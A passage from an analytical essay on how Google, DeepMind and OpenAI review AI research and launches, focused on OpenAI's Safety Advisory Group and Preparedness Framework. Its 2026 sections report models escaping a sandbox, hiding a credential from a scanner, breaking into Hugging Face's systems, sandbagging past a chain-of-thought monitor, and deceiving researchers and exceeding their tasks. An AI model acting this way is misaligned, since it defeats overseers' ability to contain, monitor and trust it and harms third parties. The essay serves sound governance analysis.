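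Google's standard review of papers had a different purpose. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that Google checked every paper for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Reuters reported in *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Insurance Journal, 2020) that Google added a further check for "sensitive topics" around June 2020. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on topics such as face analysis or categorizing people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list included dozens of topics, among them the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

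Company reviewers then read the draft, and a senior manager could still step in shortly before publication. Reuters found three papers where this had changed the text.

The first paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what YouTube and similar services show next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide "the real challenges". The authors removed all references to Google products. Their draft had raised concerns that such systems can spread disinformation, produce unfair results and add to political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

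The second paper, on translation, had a passage about Google Translate's mistakes, and the researchers softened that passage at the reviewers' request. The third showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and their reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The researchers removed a discussion of how reproducing such text might break copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the rest.

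One test of such requests is whether a reviewer with no stake in Google might have made them. The third might pass, since an outside scientist could well tell computer scientists to leave legal speculation to lawyers, and the paper kept its central finding. But Google had its own reason to want the passage gone, because the legal risk was partly its own. The request about the recommendation paper is much worse. There is no apparent scientific reason to replace a list of harms with a list of benefits, and a reader would learn less about the problem from the published version than from the draft.

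Four staff researchers told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of possible harms. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said blocking papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review amounted to "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google AI, had said that month that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That total is good evidence that Google was not suppressing the field as a whole, but it does not show how reviewers treated papers that criticised Google's products.

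### Why Timnit Gebru left

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a 12-person AI ethics team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including harm to marginalised groups. By December Gebru was no longer at Google.

Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the paper. Google says she resigned and that it accepted and sped up her resignation. Dean criticized the paper for dwelling on possible harms without discussing work under way to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" check.

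Taken alone, Dean's criticism is ordinary academic feedback. Peer reviewers often tell authors that they have ignored relevant work, and the authors usually fix this by adding a few paragraphs. But by Gebru's account, the criticism came with an order from people whose company was building the technology in question. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, but an employee who doesn't get clearance from the company can't get it elsewhere.

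An outside scientific group later accepted the paper, according to Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company*, so it must have met a normal academic standard, although Dean could still have been right about the gaps in the draft he saw. The following year, the ATRC's executives ruled that research on language models could continue only "cautiously" and required a full review before any launch. In doing so, they accepted that the technology carried serious risks, the subject of the paper.

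In February 2021 Google placed its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, 2021). Croak was to report to Dean, according to *Google to reorganise AI teams in wake of researcher’s departure* (The Star, 2021). The researchers most likely to criticise Google's AI therefore still answered to the executive who had defended the decision on Gebru's paper. Google announced the change on a Thursday and fired Mitchell the next day. *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (Tech Brew, 2021) reported that she had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

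In its progress report for 2021, Google listed what it had changed after "a prominent researcher left". It had updated its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled the size of its staff retention team. The first change addresses the real complaint, but Google described it in half a sentence, less concretely than the changes to how employees leave, and did not say who makes the final decision on a paper or how an author could appeal.

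### The new Principles and DeepMind's papers

In February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. *Google Photos Facial Recognition*, a short ethics study, paraphrases the current text as saying that Google aims to build models whose overall benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to put suitable human oversight in place.

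This matters for a council because the old list let a reviewer turn down a weapons project without asking how much good it might do, while under the new text someone has to weigh the benefits. In the hardest cases, that would be a group of executives with products to sell. They may still refuse, but a junior reviewer who objects to a profitable military contract can no longer point to a published ban that settles the matter.

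The employees who won the 2018 limits had also lost influence. According to Fortune, Google fired dozens of them in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli military. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff, "This is a business."

Two months after the revision, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its control of research papers. Some papers now had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals to publish, according to a summary in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind managers blocked some papers entirely.

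DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. That is close to an admission, though the position is reasonable for much of the research. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and published it for anyone to use, including competitors. Few companies would do so again. But Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said that projects as important as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might no longer reach other scientists so readily. Her company builds AI for science and benefits from open research, but the loss she describes would affect far more people than her customers.

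Trade secrecy does not explain everything the scientists described. They said that DeepMind had also held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A poor test result gives competitors nothing to copy, but customers and regulators could use it, and publishing a flaw in a rival's model might lead the rival to fix it. This evidence rests on what scientists told one newspaper, so it is weaker than the evidence from 2020, when Reuters saw a draft and had internal emails read to it. If the scientists are right, though, clearance has gone further than it did in 2020, when Google mostly changed the wording of papers that it went on to publish.

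A researcher with a blocked paper could resign and describe the problem in public, but many DeepMind employees in London had to sign agreements not to disparage the company as a condition of their jobs, according to Wilkins's (2026) *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, which cites a Washington Post investigation. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause, and one said its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if no court would enforce it. Google says it doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left and that new staff get a different contract, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. The researchers want Google to change the old contracts too.

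## OpenAI: how the Safety Advisory Group is set up to work

OpenAI has published more detailed rules for its leadership council, the Safety Advisory Group, than Microsoft or Google has for theirs. The group judges whether the company's most capable models are safe enough to release and recommends what to do, but it has no power to approve a launch. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it.

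The current rules are in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's frontier safety framework. OpenAI published a draft in December 2023 and replaced it with this second version in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework again, but there was no sign of a third version as of early November.

### Who sits on the group

The chief executive or his delegate appoints the chair and all the members. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, which OpenAI says should balance experience with fresh perspectives. OpenAI describes the group as "cross-functional", but the rules do not set its size or reserve seats for research, product or policy. They also don't protect members from removal during the year. A member who keeps objecting to launches can stay for another year only if the chief executive or his delegate agrees. This arrangement is close to the opposite of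 a board that selects its own members, which Schuett and colleagues considered more independent.

The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. A recommendation can therefore go forward without a vote, and in principle against the view of most members. OpenAI expects the role to rotate, which limits any one person's influence, but the chief executive picks each new chair.

OpenAI gave the group a larger role around the time of the second version. A spokesperson said the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group at that time.

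The group relies on specialists for its evidence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, whose duties included testing for dangerous abilities and working out when a model needs more safeguards. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether the team still exists matters to the group because a council of senior staff can't easily replace the people who design and run its tests.

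### Which models come before it

The framework covers only severe harms. By OpenAI's definition, these kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework would not have covered the plan for erotica in ChatGPT, for example.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely if it can describe a plausible route from the model to severe harm and can measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be one that people could not cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two capability thresholds.

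| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
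| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity must have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, as well as protection against theft. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is tighter security. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote the 2025 text, it had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, and it committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had.

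The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as any AI agent for use only inside the company that is a substantial advance on earlier systems. A major change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), can also trigger a review. This is a better starting point than Google's, where most teams did not have to ask for an AI Principles review.

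If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. It also approves the threat models, which describe how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. These two roles are the closest the group comes to having approval power, and they matter because a danger that nobody includes in a threat model will probably go untested.

OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers that it is still learning to measure. One is sandbagging, in which a model hides its real abilities by doing worse on a safety test than it could. Another is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. The group reads the research on these dangers and considers whether to recommend changing the rules.

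### From test results to a recommendation

Before a release, staff run automated tests with a preset pass mark, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold. They try to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use its most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum, since someone may later find a way to get more out of the model.

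The results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside evaluators. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold is not decisive. This is sensible when tests are imperfect, but it leaves room for argument when a launch may depend on the group's conclusion.

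OpenAI has at least sometimes resolved such doubts cautiously. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the protections planned for a model that has crossed a threshold. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a safeguard, and gives evidence of how well the safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk and notes any gaps in the information. OpenAI might guard against malicious users by relying on the model's refusals, monitoring to catch misuse quickly, or limiting access to people it trusts. Other safeguards, such as restricting the model's internet access, address harm the model might cause on its own.

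The group then has three options.

1. It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release.

OpenAI also asks the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable, since a vague demand for more caution helps nobody, but it also steers the group towards the smallest fix that might work. The list of options doesn't include recommending outright that OpenAI abandon a release, so if the group thought no fix would work, it could only keep choosing the third option.

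The group can choose to seek outside opinions on the evidence. If a danger develops suddenly, such as when a model turns out to be less safe than expected, OpenAI can ask for a fast-track review. The chair also works with the chief executive on any immediate response.

### What the chief executive and the board can do

Every recommendation goes to the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the final decision on a launch and can accept any remaining risk. The chief executive can also decide without the group, for example if it keeps asking for more tests or takes too long. OpenAI writes that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by prolonging the debate.

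This weakens the second option more than the third. Asking for further evidence may delay a launch without opposing it, but only for as long as the chief executive accepts the delay.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can see how the process works, review particular decisions and require reports from the chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The 2025 framework does not mention that authority, and it gives the board as a whole the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

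This is real power on paper, and it belongs to people whom the chief executive does not manage, but in practice it depends heavily on what the directors know and when they learn it. The rules don't require the committee to approve a launch or hear about one beforehand, nor do they require anyone to tell the committee that the chief executive has rejected a recommendation. The committee could close most of this gap by routinely asking to see every recommendation, which the rules allow.

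### A disagreement over a biology model

In a hypothetical case, a new model scores above the indicative threshold on OpenAI's biology tests. The group asks for a deep dive, and a laboratory study confirms that the model gives beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The group finds that the model has reached High.

OpenAI prepared for this situation in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened safeguards, expanded testing, worked with outside experts and added security controls. In the hypothetical case, OpenAI does similar work, but the resulting Safeguards Report describes a serious weakness in the safeguards. Testers have found a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals, and the monitoring system takes days to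 detect these requests. The group finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends giving the model only to vetted research institutions until the monitoring is faster.

The chief executive disagrees. He believes that engineers can fix the monitoring after launch, and he wants to release the model to everyone.

OpenAI has promised not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so he can't admit that the risk is too high and launch anyway. But he has the final say on whether the safeguards are good enough, and he can decide that they are even if the group disagrees.

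If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker protection, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This is one of the stricter parts of the framework, because the company can't use the exception in secret.

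The members of the group would know that the chief executive had gone against their advice, and OpenAI would have a written record of their recommendation and reasoning. The rules do not require him to write down his own reasons. Other employees could request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI can hold back highly sensitive information, and in biology that might be a lot, since explaining how the safeguards fail would help an attacker. An employee might still learn the most important fact, that the group had found the safeguards insufficient.

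That employee could report a possible violation under the company's policy for raising concerns. But a violation would be hard to show, because the framework gives the chief executive the right to make this decision.

The board could reverse the decision if it found out. OpenAI could then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although anyone who had already obtained dangerous instructions would keep them. If the company had published the weights, reversing the decision would achieve very little.

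If the chief executive rejected the group's recommendation, the public would probably not learn of it from OpenAI. For major releases, the company promises to publish what it tested, the results and its reasons for going ahead, and to describe the safeguards of any model beyond High. It may redact or summarise all of this. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation or to say whether the chief executive followed it. It does promise to disclose any other decisive context, which could arguably include an override, but the company decides what counts as decisive.

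OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It gave test results, described the safeguards at some length and said, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not mention the Safety Advisory Group. The announcement contains no evidence that anyone overrode the group, but OpenAI could have published the same sentence about safeguards if someone had.

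### How the rules have changed since 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first draft, already included the group, which received regular reports from the preparedness team. The second version made the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report the main documents for the group's decisions. The framework of Anthropic, a competing AI developer, contains a similar idea. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes the governance changes as a clarification of the process.

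The changes to the group's subject matter were larger. OpenAI dropped persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. It now handles persuasion mainly through its usage rules and misuse investigations. It moved nuclear and radiological dangers to the list of those under study. OpenAI also stopped checking safeguards by repeating the ability tests with the safeguards switched on, a method it now calls flawed. Staff now have to assess each safeguard separately.

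OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagreed in part. It judged the new version clearly better than the draft, especially for addressing the danger of a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) during internal deployment. But it found that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

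The criticism is serious because two reviewers could agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report and still disagree about whether the risk is small enough. Without a stated level of confidence, neither a chief executive who rejects the group's view nor a group that approves too easily is clearly breaking any standard.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI assessed it against the 2025 thresholds. Two weeks earlier, after early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving another of its models, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations in the work, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the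 Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the group's powers would change.

Review during training is likely to increase. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for this, but none of the posts listed under its *Safety* news between 7 October and 9 November announced a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

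### The group's part in the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the older framework referred to thousands of deaths. It also covers loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped. But OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand, so a reviewer may have little to examine on that risk before a launch.

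Under this framework, OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgment out of date. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate", which gives the company a good deal of freedom. In the biology case, someone would have to argue in writing for the release after the group had found the safeguards insufficient. Investigators could later compare that document with the group's advice, which makes an override a little more uncomfortable but gives the group no more power. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release, and under that framework the chief executive has the final say.

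The group can propose changes to the newer framework, as can several senior officers, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and preparedness. OpenAI's legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, which, according to this document, is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. They also go to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU rules. OpenAI must then publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

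The directors will therefore see any important change to this document, but nothing guarantees that they will see an override. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow a different process, in which the group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. This lets him reduce the group's powers against its advice, unless the board steps in.

### The case for and against the override

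The first argument for making the group advisory is accountability. If one person makes the decision, the board knows whom to question or dismiss. If the group could block a launch, the chief executive could blame it for a delay, and the group could blame him for not funding the safeguards it wanted. The chief executive also controls the money and staff needed to carry out the group's recommendations.

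An advisory group may also be more candid, because its members can report a worrying result without having to decide whether the company should release a product it has spent heavily on. And a chief executive may be more willing to appoint known critics to a group that can't veto his decisions.

The other main argument is speed. If staff discover that a released model is helping someone prepare an attack, the company should be able to shut it off without waiting for a committee meeting. The rule against filibusters helps here because it lets the chief executive be more cautious than the group, as well as less cautious.

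The Future of Life Institute was not persuaded, and in July 2026 its first recommendation to OpenAI was to end the override. Its panel of seven experts gave OpenAI a C for governance and accountability and a C+ for its safety frameworks, a category in which Anthropic received the highest mark, a B-. The institute also wants measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce, and a commitment to notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It complained that it could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's rules are clear that no body below the board can do so at OpenAI.

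The need for speed does not really justify the override that worries the institute. An emergency may require someone to withdraw a model within minutes, but a launch can almost always wait a few days. OpenAI could let the chief executive stop or restrict a model alone, but require the board's agreement before he releases one against the group's advice. He would remain the one person in charge of the company and would lose only the power to take the greater risk alone. This would cause some delay, and directors would have to understand technical disputes well enough to settle them.

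Ending the chief executive's power to reject the group's findings would also achieve little if the appointment rules stayed the same. He could still replace members when their terms ended, or choose a chair who agreed with him, since the chair makes the group's final decisions. To make a veto last, OpenAI would have to give the board a say over who joins and leaves the group.

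## OpenAI: what the events of 2026 show about its review bodies

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training, delayed one model and shelved another because of safety concerns. Its Safety Advisory Group advised on at least one of the year's big decisions, the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. When OpenAI announced the earlier training pauses, it reported only what "we" had decided, and named neither the group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a review body had any part in the pauses, the delay or the shelving.

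| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Who decided, by OpenAI's account | Part played by a review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in internal use of a long-running model (early summer) | Behaviour that staff saw while monitoring it | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Halt to some research work (July) | The break-in at Hugging Face | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Pauses in training and in work on Astra (August) | The break-in, and Astra's test results | "We" | Not mentioned |
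| Release of GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | New safeguards were ready | "OpenAI leadership" | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Internal tests | The company | Unclear |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a milder warning before the year's main incident. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff were trying out a model that could work on its own for very long periods. They told it to post its results from one task only in Slack, but it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. On another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI stopped internal use of the model, turned these failures into tests, added a monitor that can pause a session,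 and then restored limited access.

The more serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that another, which OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named, played a key role and that the company has since deactivated it.

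The Safety Advisory Group mainly reads test results, but here the testing itself caused the harm, before there was a finished report to review. To prevent a repeat, a review body would have to approve the conditions of the most dangerous tests in advance.

OpenAI immediately paused workloads in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each one separately before letting it resume. It also asked METR to audit the incident independently, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Such outside checks are rare in the history of these councils, and this one let METR see the company's failures as well as its rules.

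### The pauses in August

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the company followed its rules, the group took part that night, but the announcement does not mention the group.

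On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This suggests that the head of research supported the measures, though he may not have made the decision himself.

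The pause covered a significant number of workloads, but Astra training that already met the new requirements could continue. Because the framework required a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, someone had to decide that the new controls were good enough for part of the work to go on. That judgment probably mattered more than the pause itself. The group exists to answer this sort of question, but OpenAI did not say who made the judgment.

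OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public that it was on hold, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The explanation is plausible, since the company had spent weeks isolating its systems and extending its monitoring, but here too a reader can't tell whether anyone outside the research teams checked that the requirements had been met.

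OpenAI was more specific about who can stop a run while it is under way. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas at a launch the chief executive can accept the remaining risk himself. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

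This arrangement gives people on call the power to stop a run, which makes sense in an emergency because they can act much faster than a council. A council would contribute earlier, by deciding which alarms should stop a run, and later, by deciding when the run may resume.

### What the system card reveals about the Astra release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after it first suspected that the model was Critical. The same day, it published a summary of the main safety findings, *Safety overview* (2026), which does not mention the Safety Advisory Group. In the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation" and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

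OpenAI itself confirms here that the group reviewed the most dangerous model the company had broadly released, and that the steps came in the order the framework sets out. But OpenAI did not state what the group recommended. The sentence most naturally means that the group supported the release, but it would also be accurate if the group had wanted a narrower release, or if its members had disagreed and the chair had decided.

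They would have had something to disagree about in the system card, though much of its evidence was encouraging. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted nearby targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on those targets in 55% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra also set off roughly half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

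OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote there. In one experiment, researchers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so on purpose. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

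The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found behaviour similar to what had happened in July. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. With clearer instructions, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not say how far the results would apply to real systems.

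Sandbagging matters to the Safety Advisory Group because the group judges models largely by their test scores. OpenAI had already given Astra the highest rating in cybersecurity, so hidden ability there would have changed little. The scores mattered more in biology, where OpenAI kept Astra at High, below Critical, because it stayed under the threshold on all four of the new tests for Critical. There was no sign that Astra had deliberately underperformed on those tests, but a careful reviewer would still want to know how far to trust them, and the group's answer is not public.

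OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not give the limit alongside the promise. A published figure would strengthen the group considerably, because a chief executive who wanted to launch a less monitorable model would have to break a stated rule rather than just disagree with his advisers.

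OpenAI may also have given outsiders less to read than it had promised. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said in mid-September that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including ones on the danger of losing control of a model. If the watchdog is right, the missing documents are among those most likely to show how OpenAI weighed the conflicting evidence.

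### The model that OpenAI shelved

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

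OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the strongest evidence of restraint at the company in 2026. The model had a name and a planned launch month, and OpenAI dropped it on a known date. Shelving a model wastes much of the money spent on training it, whereas a delay of a few weeks can fit into an ordinary schedule.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. Her statement suggests that a specialist team raised the objection. It doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against the launch, whether executives withdrew the model before the group had to rule on it, or whether the board's committee was consulted. The group may not have been the natural body to decide, because the Preparedness Framework covers severe harm from particular abilities, and a model can lie to its users without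 crossing any of those thresholds.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers who leave an agent to work alone need it to follow instructions and stay within its task, so the faults that made the model unsafe would also have made it a worse product. A harder test of OpenAI's reviewers would be a model that customers loved and that behaved well in ordinary use but gave dangerous help to a few people.

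On 18 November OpenAI described its stricter requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* and said they were slowing its releases. The requirements cover research, internal deployment and public release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

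An automatic stop is in some ways a better restraint than a council, because it takes effect without anyone having to persuade an executive. Microsoft's list of restricted uses has a similar advantage. But someone chooses what triggers the stop and can loosen the settings later, when the monitors have interrupted too much valuable work. If the group had to approve such changes, it would have more control over daily research than it gets from advising on launches.

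### What else could explain the pauses

A defender of OpenAI's review bodies can point out that the company stopped training during a race with other developers, accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and abandoned a planned launch. Companies that only want to look careful usually choose something less disruptive. The group's recommendation on Astra also shows that the formal process was running in the same period, so the group probably played some part in the other decisions.

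Even so, the group may not have been what led OpenAI to delay Astra, because other pressures also favoured delay. OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, which would have alarmed any management. The framework had already committed the company to a halt at Critical. The White House was also watching, and an official there told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Staff may also have influenced the decision, since 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and OpenAI put the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement.

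These explanations don't rule out a role for the group. The commitment to halt only takes effect when someone judges that a model may be Critical, and under the rules the group makes that judgment first. The group may well have turned several vague pressures into a definite recommendation. A company that finishes the necessary repairs in two weeks has no reason to wait longer, so the sceptic's other complaint, that the pauses were short, is weaker than it looks.

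On balance, the events are good evidence that OpenAI's safety work as a whole can stop valuable projects, at least after a public failure. They are weak evidence about the Safety Advisory Group and almost no evidence about the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI could easily provide better evidence. It has already disclosed in a system card that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and adding the date, the content and any conditions would rarely help an attacker.

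### How concerns reach the review bodies

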